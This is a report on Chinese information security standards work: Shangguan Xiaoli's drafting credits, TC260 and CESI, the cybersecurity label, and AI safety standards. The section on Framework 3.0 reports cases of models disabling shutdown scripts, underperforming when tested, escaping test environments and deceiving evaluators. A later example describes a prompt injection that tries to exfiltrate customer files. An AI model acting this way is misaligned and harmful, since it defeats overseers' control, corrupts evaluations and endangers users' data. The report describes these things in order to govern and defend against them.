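# Shangguan Xiaoli and information security standards at CESI and TC260

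## Shangguan Xiaoli's posts and the institutions behind them

Shangguan Xiaoli (上官晓丽) is a Chinese specialist in information security standards, which set out how organisations and products should protect data and computer systems. The name appears in the drafter lists of national standards from 2010 and 2016. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a public research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), houses the secretariat, which runs the committee from day to day. There is still no dated source for Shangguan's position as a CESI researcher on the secretariat's staff.

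Standards officials matter in China because the statutes on data and AI state many duties broadly and leave much of the detail to technical documents. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot or customer database complies will often end up reading the standard. In the lecture slides *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展*, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology (洪, 2023) paired planned standards with the articles of the Personal Information Protection Law that they would support. He matched a guide to automated decision-making with Article 24, and requirements for handling minors' data with Article 31. The Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project with funding from the European Commission and the European standards bodies, follows TC260 closely. SESEC (2024) observed that several AI standards then under discussion corresponded directly to the government's interim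 rules on generative AI services.

Very little information is available about Shangguan's posts. Searches pairing the Chinese name with CESI, CESI's cybersecurity research centre, the secretariat, and the committee's old and new names found no staff page, appointment notice or press report. They therefore did not establish Shangguan's job title, the year Shangguan joined CESI or whether Shangguan still works there, when any work for the secretariat began, or any rank in TC260 or its working groups. A drafter list helps only a little, because it links a name to a text in a given year but gives no job title.

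Shangguan's absence from SESEC's reports on the committee means little. The people from CESI whom the reports name had a speaking slot or a chair. Hao Chunliang spoke on AI standards in December 2024, and Guo Nan, a CESI vice president, had a place on the plenary programme in March 2026. A staff member who edits drafts or arranges meetings has no obvious reason to appear there. The committee's membership list could settle part of the question.

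### CESI, TC260 and the secretariat

CESI dates from 1963. A CESI engineer's profile on a website of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) describes it as a public institution directly under MIIT that started out writing individual standards and later took on testing, calibration, certification, training and industry research. CESI therefore both helps write standards and checks products and organisations against them.

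TC260 is younger; according to Hong, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, approved its creation in April 2002. SESEC says it is supervised by the SAC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data. The CAC seems to be the senior partner, since it gives the committee professional guidance and its people have held the chair. In May 2023 Hong listed Zhao Zeliang as chairman, giving his affiliation by the Communist Party name that the CAC also uses. By December 2024 the chairman was Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, who was still listed in the post in SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

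In 2023 the committee had five vice-chairmen, from the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the State Cryptography Administration and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Several of the agencies that police networks and encryption therefore held leadership posts on the committee that writes the technical rules. The committee also had 100 members and more than 650 member organisations, so it is unlikely that one staff member could steer its output alone.

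Yang Jianjun of CESI was secretary-general in May 2023. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* lists Yang Xudong as secretary-general in September 2025, the latest firm date for the post. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) also lists a Yang Xudong, affiliated with MIIT's electronic information department, as vice chairman of a different committee. This may or may not be the same person.

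The committee changed its name between May 2023 and September 2024. Hong's slides use the old name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (信安标委 for short in Chinese). SESEC's *China Launches Cybersecurity Week* (2024), about an event that September, uses the new one, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (网安标委). SESEC went back to the old name in a report three months later, so English usage is not a reliable way to find the exact date of the change. The code TC260 stayed the same. The change makes a career like Shangguan's harder to trace, because earlier and later documents are under different names.

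TC260's working groups do most of its technical work. In September 2025 there were seven, for cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, security management, data security and emerging technologies. In spring 2026 the committee added a group on AI security, WG9, and a study group on international standards under Lin Ning, a CESI researcher. The groups meet at "Standards Weeks", which TC260 has held twice a year since 2017. In Haikou in December 2024, over 900 experts from more than 300 organisations went through nearly a hundred projects and proposals. By April 2026, TC260 had published over 400 national standards and had more than 80 in development, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*.

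The secretariat links TC260 to CESI. Hong identifies it as CESI's cybersecurity research centre, and SESEC equates it with CESI itself. A document that the secretariat issues in its own name therefore comes out of CESI, but readers cannot tell from that name which of the secretariat's staff wrote it.

### From proposal to published standard

Chinese national standards have the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. Almost all of TC260's standards are recommended. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) includes a mandatory exception, GB 46864-2025, on wiping data from electronic products.

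A recommended standard can still matter when a law creates a duty and the standard explains how to meet it. For example, the Personal Information Protection Law requires compliance audits. In December 2024, WG8, the data security group, was considering a standard on how to conduct them, which was later published as GB/T 46903-2025.

A standard begins as a proposal that an organisation brings to a working group. WG8 alone had 14 new proposals on its agenda in spring 2026. Two of them had the same title, on technical specifications for labelling network data, but were listed under different organisations, so they were presumably competing.

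A proposal that succeeds becomes a project with a code. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), for instance, lists project 20260949-T-469, on classification requirements for consumer connected devices, as "under drafting". The text then goes through several versions, and Hong's table of unfinished standards uses the Chinese label for each: a working draft (草案), a draft for public comment (征求意见稿), a draft for review (送审稿) and a draft for approval (报批稿). After approval, the standard gets its GB or GB/T number and its year.

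The secretariat's role at each of these steps is less clear. A 2016 CAC document, cited by Hong, makes TC260 as a whole responsible for organising project applications, submissions for review and submissions for approval. As the committee's standing office, the secretariat probably handles much of this work. But neither Hong nor SESEC breaks the work down by office, so we can only guess who checks the comments or signs off the review draft.

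The secretariat's role is much clearer for the documents it issues itself, which include technical reports and practice guides. Five technical reports were due for release at the March 2026 plenary, on AI agents, smart driving, industrial embodied AI, 6G and satellite communication networks. The practice guides give technical guidance but are not national standards.

Three practice guides from September 2026 illustrate how the secretariat works. All three deal with erasing data, the subject of the mandatory GB 46864. Jin (金, 2026), in *三项网络安全标准实践指南发布*, reported for the *People's Daily* that the secretariat brought together more than 30 storage-chip makers, electronics manufacturers, recyclers and third-party bodies to write them, with guidance from the CAC and MIIT. One guide gives the specific commands for block erasure on semiconductor storage. Another tells recyclers what to record in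 an erasure log and how to use an erasure mark. The last covers phones and tablets, and Jin notes that it can also serve as a reference for the regulators who license telecoms equipment, so a non-binding document could influence licensing decisions.

### The cybersecurity label

China's new cybersecurity label for consumer devices shows how these institutions work together. In November 2025 the CAC published draft measures for a label on internet-connected products, to be introduced one product category at a time, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 the TC260 secretariat issued a draft practice guide setting out security requirements against which connected cameras could be tested for the label. At the Standards Week that opened on 31 March, WG5 (the security assessment group) took up a proposal for a national standard based on the guide.

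SESEC describes the practice guide as the testing basis for the scheme, so the scheme could go ahead before a national standard had gone through all its drafts. The proposed standard covers home cameras but not those for public security use. Its three levels are basic, enhanced and leading.

By the autumn, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security had finalised the label measures as a joint document. On 20 November 2026 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published draft rules for the next products, smart door locks and smart speakers, with comments open until 20 December. Under the draft, CESI would register the labels and publish information about them.

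For a door lock, the procedure would go like this:

- The manufacturer decides whether to take part, since the label is voluntary.
- A laboratory tests the lock on hardware, software, communications, data protection and security assurance. One, two or three stars correspond to the three levels, and a lock earns a level only if it meets every applicable requirement at that level. Strong encryption cannot make up for weak hardware.
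- For one or two stars the manufacturer may use its own laboratory, though for two stars that laboratory needs national accreditation. For three stars an outside body must also carry out penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.
- The manufacturer files the test report, a declaration of conformity and other papers with CESI, which has ten working days to check them. If they pass, CESI registers the lock and publishes its label, which is valid for three years.

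Similar models can share a test. The laboratory tests one model fully and then checks a random sample of 10% of the models in the group, rounded up, so it would sample three models from a group of 23 locks. Models in a group must have the same main chip, firmware version and login methods, among other things. Speakers must also have the same provider, brand and generation of any built-in AI model, so two otherwise identical speakers with different AI models would need separate tests.

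CESI reviews the paperwork, and the lock rules do not require it to retest the product. It must cancel a registration if the papers were false, if the lock does not match its star rating or if the manufacturer stops technical support. A manufacturer that forges a label or uses one in false advertising cannot register anything for a year from the public notice of the violation. CESI also refuses reports from a laboratory that fakes results for the same period. Government departments remain responsible for legal penalties.

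CESI's secretariat drafted the test requirements for cameras, and CESI would keep the register for locks and speakers. CESI also regularly does testing, and the draft lock rules contain no clause on whether it may test products that it then registers. Manufacturers might reasonably raise this before the comment period closes.

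## National standards that name Shangguan Xiaoli as a drafter

The forewords of four TC260 standards, dating from 2010 to 2025, name Shangguan as a main drafter. These forewords are the firmest evidence of what Shangguan has worked on.

| Standard | Subject | Issued | Shangguan's place in the list | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 25069-2010 | Glossary of information security terms | 2 September 2010 | 4th of 10 | GB/T 25069-2022 |
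| GB/T 22080-2016 | Requirements for information security management systems | 29 August 2016 | 1st of about 20 | GB/T 22080-2025 |
| GB/T 29246-2017 | Overview and vocabulary for those systems | 29 December 2017 | 2nd of 11 | GB/T 29246-2023 |
| GB/T 45577-2025 | Method for assessing data security risks | 25 April 2025 | 12th of 40 | GB/T 45577-2025 |

All four lists come from copies on commercial or file-sharing websites, and none has yet been confirmed by an official copy or the national standards database. The 2016 credit has slightly better support because two translations from the same vendor both list Shangguan first. One is a rough machine translation that renders the drafter You Qi's name as "in particular", presumably because the characters can also mean that.

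The four credits very probably belong to one person, because Shangguan is an uncommon two-character surname and the drafter lists share other names. Xu Yuna is on the 2010, 2016 and 2017 lists, and Luo Fengying is on the 2010 and 2017 lists. The link to the 2025 list is a little weaker, but that list shares Cheng Yuqi with the 2016 list and Zuo Xiaodong with the 2017 list. Only the 2010 copy prints Shangguan's name in Chinese characters, so one or more of the credits could still belong to a different person whose name sounds the same.

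CESI is the only organisation that took part in drafting all four standards (in 2010 under an earlier Chinese name). This fits the description of Shangguan as a CESI researcher, but the evidence is only circumstantial because each foreword lists the people and the drafting organisations separately, without matching them up.

### The glossary

The Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology--Glossary* (2010) defines Chinese terms and gives their English equivalents. Its three parts cover general concepts, technology and management. Its stated purpose is to help people understand the concepts, write other security standards and exchange ideas within China and abroad.

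The standard distinguishes security events from security incidents. A security *event* (事态) is a recognised state of a system, service or network that suggests a possible breach of policy, a failed safeguard or a new situation that may matter for security. A security *incident* (事件) is one or more unwanted or harmful events that are very likely to damage the business and threaten security. Ten failed logins at three in the morning would be an event, but not necessarily an incident. A supplier whose contract requires it to report incidents needs to be able to tell the two apart.

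The glossary defines the English word "cracker" twice, under two different Chinese terms. Both definitions describe someone who tries to break into another person's system.

A new edition replaced it on 1 October 2022. Code of China's *GB/T 25069-2022 Information security techniques—Terminology (English)* lists 29 standards that refer to the new edition, on subjects including vehicle gateways, health data and gait recognition. One of them is GB/T 45577-2025, the most recent standard to credit Shangguan, which therefore takes its basic vocabulary from the new edition of the earliest standard to do so. It is not known whether the 2022 drafter list still includes Shangguan.

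### GB/T 22080 and ISO/IEC 27001

An information security management system is the set of policies, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to manage its information security. The main international standard for these systems is ISO/IEC 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Standardization Administration of China's *Information technology* (2016), numbered GB/T 22080-2016, is an identical adoption of the 2013 edition, meaning a translation with the same requirements.

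Shangguan is listed first among the drafters, but the Chinese team translated the requirements rather than devising them. It also added two annexes comparing the structure and key terms with those of the previous Chinese edition, from 2008. This was still responsible work, because an organisation's staff and outside assessors can use the text to judge whether the organisation meets its security requirements.

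The standard applies to organisations of any type or size. An organisation that claims to conform cannot leave out anything in clauses 4 to 10, which set out a repeating cycle. The machine-translated copy, *GB/T 22080-2025 (GB/T 22080-2016) PDF English*, details most of the steps. An invented dental clinic with 12 staff, eight laptops and an outside firm that runs its backups serves as an example of how they work.

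The clinic first sets the scope. It has to consider its own circumstances, the requirements of patients, regulators and others, and where its work depends on other organisations. It decides to cover patient records and the booking system, and writes this down. It must also account for the backups that another firm runs, because the standard requires control over outsourced processes.

Then it assesses the risks. The standard requires criteria for accepting a risk, an owner for each risk, and an estimate of how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. It does not prescribe a scoring method. The clinic scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies them and accepts anything up to 8:

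- A stolen laptop gets 3 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, which makes 15.
- A backup that fails when the clinic needs it gets 2 and 5, which makes 10.
- A waiting-room screen that shows patients' surnames gets 3 and 2, which makes 6, so the clinic accepts this risk.

The clinic chooses controls for the other two risks. It encrypts the laptops so that a thief would get the hardware but not the records, which cuts the consequence from 5 to 2 and the score from 15 to 6. It also tests the backups monthly, which cuts the likelihood of a failure from 2 to 1 and the score from 10 to 5.

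The clinic must then compare its chosen controls with Annex A, the standard's reference list, to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which gives the reasons for including each control, whether the control is in place, and the reasons for leaving out any control in Annex A. The clinic leaves out secure software development because it writes no software. The practice manager, who owns both risks, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

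Some months later, the clinic holds an internal audit. The auditor has to be objective and impartial, so the practice manager should not audit their own plan, and the clinic brings in a colleague from another practice. The auditor finds that seven laptops are encrypted and one, bought in the spring, is not. The clinic encrypts that laptop, but it also has to look for the cause, and finds that new laptops go straight from the shop to the staff. It changes its buying procedure and checks at the next audit that the change has worked. Top management also reviews the whole system at planned intervals, and the clinic repeats the risk assessment regularly and whenever it plans a major change.

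The standard mostly specifies the procedure and leaves the level of protection to the organisation. If the clinic had set its threshold at 15, it could have accepted the laptop risk and encrypted nothing, as long as the practice manager agreed and no law or contract required more. A customer can infer from a claim to follow GB/T 22080 that an organisation manages its risks in an orderly way, but not how much risk it tolerates.

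The replacement edition came into force on 1 January 2026. According to *GB/T 22080-2025 PDF English*, it is identical to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. The cycle is much the same, but there is a new clause on planning changes to the system. An organisation must also decide whether climate change is relevant to it. The clinic, for example, might ask whether its server room could flood. There is no evidence on whether Shangguan worked on this edition.

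### Related standards

Shangguan is named as a drafter of a second standard in the management system family, GB/T 29246-2017. The Standardization Administration of China's *Information technology* (2017), as it is titled, introduces the family and defines its terms. It is a translation of ISO/IEC 27000:2016. It defines 89 terms, up from 46 in the 2012 edition, and the number of standards in the family rose from 10 to 19.

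The 2017 standard's definitions do not always match those in the 2010 glossary. The glossary defines an attack as an attempt, within an information system, to destroy, disclose, alter or disable the system or its information, including by stealing data. The 2017 definition covers similar attempts against any "asset" and adds unauthorised access and use. A burglar who takes paper files from a cabinet would arguably be an attacker under the 2017 definition but not the 2010 one. Shangguan is named as a drafter of both standards, but the 2017 wording came from the international text, so the difference is not evidence that Shangguan had changed position.

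Shangguan may also have helped draft GB/T 22081-2016, the Standardization Administration of China's *Code of practice for information security controls* (2016), which gives guidance on choosing and implementing the controls that GB/T 22080 calls for. It came out on the same day as GB/T 22080-2016, and the same organisations head its list of drafters in the same order. The two teams probably overlapped, but Shangguan's credit is unconfirmed without the individual names. A 2024 edition has since replaced GB/T 22081-2016.

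The 2025 credit is different because GB/T 45577 is about data security, and its foreword does not describe it as an adoption of an international standard. *GB/T 45577-2025 PDF English* lists 17 drafting organisations, including CESI, several government security centres, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Kuaishou and Huawei. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The credit is the only confirmed sign of Shangguan's standards work after 2017.

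Shangguan has no confirmed credit on an AI security standard. SESEC's list of published standards includes four from 2025 on generative AI, covering services, training data, data annotation and the labelling of AI-generated content. Whether Shangguan helped draft any of these is unconfirmed.

### How much a drafter list can show

Being named on a drafter list is good evidence that someone took part. Being listed early may also suggest a leading role, and the 2016 credit is the best sign that Shangguan had one.

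But the forewords do not explain the order of the names, and it may have other causes. In 2016 CESI was the first organisation listed and Shangguan the first person. In 2017 both were second, with CESI listed after the company China Electronics Cyberspace Great Wall. Shangguan's position may therefore partly reflect CESI's. Seniority may also matter, since the first name on the 2025 list is Yang Jianjun, who was TC260's secretary-general in 2023. Shangguan is twelfth of the 40 people on that list, but this does not show how much of the drafting Shangguan did.

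The lists also do not show who wrote which clause. Even if they did, a clause would be poor evidence of its drafter's opinions, because the text goes through public comment and review before approval, and a drafter who was overruled can still be named in the foreword.

SAC/TC260's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft of the standard on generative AI services, has headings for the drafting organisations and drafters but lists none. A search of drafts alone could therefore miss people named in the published version.

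### SC 27

ISO/IEC 27001 comes from SC 27, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. SC 27 has 55 participating and 39 observing members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). One of its five working groups, WG 1, handles management systems. TC260 is SC 27's Chinese mirror committee, so it follows SC 27's work and contributes to it on China's behalf. Helping to produce the Chinese edition of an SC 27 standard is national work, though, and does not by itself give anyone a role in SC 27.

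SC 27 met in Wuhan from 16 to 24 April 2018, which would have been convenient for Shangguan to attend. Fumy and Humphreys (2018), in *Letter of Appreciations and Press Relaase*, reported delegates from 30 countries, including many from TC260. Delegates worked on adding privacy protection to ISO/IEC 27001 and revising ISO/IEC 27002, the source of GB/T 22081. China also proposed new work on data security. A forum the day before drew more than 680 people.

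The press release does not mention Shangguan. The only Chinese participants it names are officials who gave speeches or hosted events, and Yang Jianjun, who headed the delegation. It does not name ordinary delegates, so Shangguan may or may not have been in Wuhan.

Shangguan is not among SC 27's officers as of August 2026. Four of the officers are from China, and one of them, Fu Zhigao, supports the convenor of WG 1. The same name is on the drafter list of GB/T 22080-2016, so one of Shangguan's co-drafters may now help run the group responsible for the original international standard. Shangguan could also be one of SC 27's more than 2,000 registered experts, whom its public page does not name.

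## Data and AI security standards, and Shangguan Xiaoli's public part in them

Shangguan's closest thing to a public part in data and AI security standards is a drafting credit on GB/T 45577-2025, the standard for assessing data security risks. Searches found no talk, interview, article or other contributor credit on either subject, but the searches worked poorly with the Chinese name and may have missed something. Shangguan could have contributed to TC260's 2019 white paper on AI security standards or to its later AI Safety Governance Framework, but neither contribution is confirmed. The rest of this section therefore describes the committee's work.

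The white paper made recommendations on how to develop and apply AI security standards. It called for faster work on standards in key areas, more training for specialists, better supply chain management and early warnings about high-risk AI, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The summary is machine-generated, and no editor has reviewed it yet.

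### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's framework lists the risks of AI and what developers, users and governments should do about them. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why a cybersecurity committee's framework covers lost jobs and AI escaping human control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), released on 9 September, was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China launched in 2023. By SESEC's count, it covers three kinds of inherent risk (in models and algorithms, in data, and in systems) and four kinds of application risk. A chatbot making up a court case is an example of an inherent risk, while a fraudster using a sound model to fake someone's voice is an application risk.

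Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a third group of risks for AI's wider effects on society, such as disruption to employment and excessive emotional dependence on AI. This was partly a reorganization, since version 1.0 had mixed these non-technical risks in with the application risks, according to SESEC's *China's Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Security* (2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks.

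The more important change was a new governance principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In a commentary cited by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the move from simply preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap". Praise was to be expected, since the commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, but outside analysts noticed the change too. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

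TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the drafting bodies included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. It does not mention CESI, which may be one of the research institutes it does not name.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives separate categories to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and to embodied AI, such as robots. Agents were not new to the committee, which already had two documents on them in development a year earlier. Version 3.0 divides their risks into four types, which an invented office agent that orders printer paper can illustrate:

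- **Identity and permissions.** The agent only needs to place orders, but it can also approve invoices.
- **Reasoning and planning.** Someone asks it to save money on paper, and it cancels a contract that the office still needs.
- **Tools.** A price-comparison plug-in feeds it false prices.
- **Memory.** It stores a fraudster's bank details as the supplier's and uses them again next month.

Mistakes by embodied AI have physical consequences. Glare on a sensor could make a robot misjudge where a person is standing, and a fault in one warehouse robot could spread to the others. The framework also has a new category for AI's impact on cybersecurity, which covers people with little skill launching complex attacks and agents that start attacks themselves while pursuing a legitimate task.

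Version 3.0 treats loss of control partly as a fault in today's models, such as taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities or refusing instructions. A boxed text cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box does not identify the models or the reports, so readers cannot check these cases from the framework alone. The preface also discusses future AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control.

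Some of the risks are more political. One safety risk listed in the section on supply chains is that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The phrase probably refers mainly to the United States, which the framework does not name here.

None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use the framework as a yardstick for companies, and that companies could win users' trust by following it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. That seems plausible, since a document without legal force is much quicker to revise than a law.

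The methods for checking companies are less developed than the list of risks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology support centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

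### WG9 and its two mandatory standards

TC260 used to handle AI standards in its emerging technologies group. WG9, the new AI security group, is now responsible for proposing an overall scheme for these standards and writing them. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who also spoke on AI security at the March 2026 plenary. SESEC counted 89 member organisations, including the Chinese businesses of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Membership lets these companies join the group's discussions, but it does not show how much influence they have.

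WG9 discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in development at its first meeting. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) includes AI that writes code, AI used by minors, and large models in government. Two of WG9's projects would be mandatory standards.

GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, is a recent precedent for this. It took effect in September 2025 alongside government rules on the same subject. TC260 published six practice guides to help companies follow it.

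One of the proposed mandatory standards covers "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI that behaves like a person, such as a companion chatbot. The CAC published draft measures for these services in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026, and WG9 now has to revise its draft standard to match. The draft has a basic and an enhanced level. Members have debated how to prevent over-reliance, how finely to classify services, how to protect children and how users should control what a companion remembers. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027.

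The other would set basic security requirements for agent applications. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting. The requirements would cover agents on phones, computers and wearables or in the cloud, provided they can use system or local tools to carry out tasks. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have to control an agent's permissions and use of tools, keep logs, allow a person to intervene in high-risk operations and provide an emergency shutdown.

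WG9 was still working on the agent standard in the summer. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that the standard was the main subject of the group's third full meeting, on 18 July. Members also voted on whether to move six guidance documents to the comment stage. These cover AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. The source is a news-digest account on the Chinese portal Sina, so these details need better confirmation.

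### Are binding rules for agents too early?

Some stakeholders told WG9 that the definition of an agent is unclear, that the technology is immature and that binding rules at this stage could hold back innovation.

The definition matters because a mandatory standard applies to everyone within its scope. An assistant that sets a phone alarm and one that transfers money both use system tools. If both count as agents, the developer of the alarm assistant might have to pay for monitoring and an emergency shutdown that would protect very few people.

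The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have not worked very well. In September 2025, TC260 experts complained of weak incentives to follow AI security standards and unclear penalties for ignoring them. Many small and medium-sized companies complied only superficially or not at all. A company that pays for proper safeguards may lose business to a cheaper rival that lacks them.

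Wen also rejects the idea that safety rules hold back innovation. He argues that unsafe innovation can do more damage, so society may not benefit from it. He proposes stricter safeguards for riskier uses and lighter ones elsewhere. This answers the general worry about innovation better than it answers the complaint about definitions, because someone still has to decide which agents are risky.

The TC260 experts also complained that many AI standards were too general to measure, too uniform for different industries and too slow to keep up with the technology. Making a vague standard mandatory would not fix these problems, and it could leave companies guessing what the law requires.

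The case for binding rules seems strongest for a few basic safeguards, such as logs, a way to stop the agent and human approval for dangerous actions, which should remain useful even if the technology changes. The objection about definitions is harder to dismiss, but the drafters could partly meet it by basing each duty on what an agent can do. The alarm assistant would then have very few duties, and the agent that moves money would have many.

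### Data processing by AI agents

In spring 2026, WG8, the data security group, took up a more detailed proposal on how agents should handle data. An organisation can largely decide in advance which data a conventional system will use, and check the design before launch. But an agent chooses while it runs which files to open, which tools to call and what to remember, so a check before launch can miss a lot.

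The proposal covers how agents handle data, from collection to deletion. It would apply to organisations that design, develop, deploy, operate or maintain agents. SESEC describes four main controls, and an invented example shows how they might work. A water company's agent can read customer accounts, book repairs with an outside contractor and adjust valves. A customer emails the company to report low water pressure and mentions needing a steady supply for dialysis at home.

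While the agent is running, the system checks its actions at key points, including when it retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Each time, the system confirms that the agent has permission and is using only the data it needs. For a repair, the agent may look up the customer's address, but the system blocks it from opening the payment history, which the repair does not require. When the agent tries to save the fact about dialysis, the system checks again. The company might have permission to keep this fact only for a list of priority households.

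The agent can reach only the systems on an approved list, and it passes on as little context as possible. The contractor receives the address, the fault and a time for the visit, but not the whole email. If a later message contains a hidden instruction to send customer files to an unknown website and the agent follows it, the transfer fails because the website is not on the list. The list offers less protection if an attacker misuses a tool that is on it.

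**Tracing of derived data.** The agent summarises the email as "priority customer, medical need" and tags the account. It also turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning. The proposal would apply the original email's security requirements, and any restrictions on its data, to the summary, tag and vector. If the customer withdraws permission to keep the medical information, the company has to delete the email and also find everything the agent made from it.

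This is probably the hardest control to put into practice. The agent may have combined the medical detail with reports from a dozen neighbours in a summary about the whole street. The company would need to record the source of each piece of information when the agent created the summary, because working it out afterwards could be impossible.

The proposal calls for stronger controls where agents affect critical infrastructure or state authorities, or automate high-risk operations. These include mandatory "human dual verification where necessary", which presumably means that two people must approve an action. For example, if the agent found that closing a valve would restore the customer's pressure but cut off a school for two hours, it could recommend closing the valve, but two employees would have to agree first.

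Much depends on what "where necessary" means. If every small valve adjustment needs two approvals, tired staff may start clicking "yes" without reading, but if very few do, the agent could cut off the school on its own. The final text would need to specify which actions are serious enough to need two approvals, or at least how a company should decide.

The proposal and WG9's mandatory standard both cover agents' data, tools and high-risk operations. Unless the two groups coordinate, a developer could face different requirements for the same approval step.

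WG8 also considered a separate proposal to protect the personal information of people who use AI. Services would offer a privacy mode that keeps a user's data out of the cloud and out of training. Users could also opt out of training with a single control, no more than four clicks away. Data a user deletes would have to stop appearing in the AI's answers. That could be difficult if a model has already trained on the data, because models can retain sensitive information in their parameters and leak it later, according to Framework 3.0.
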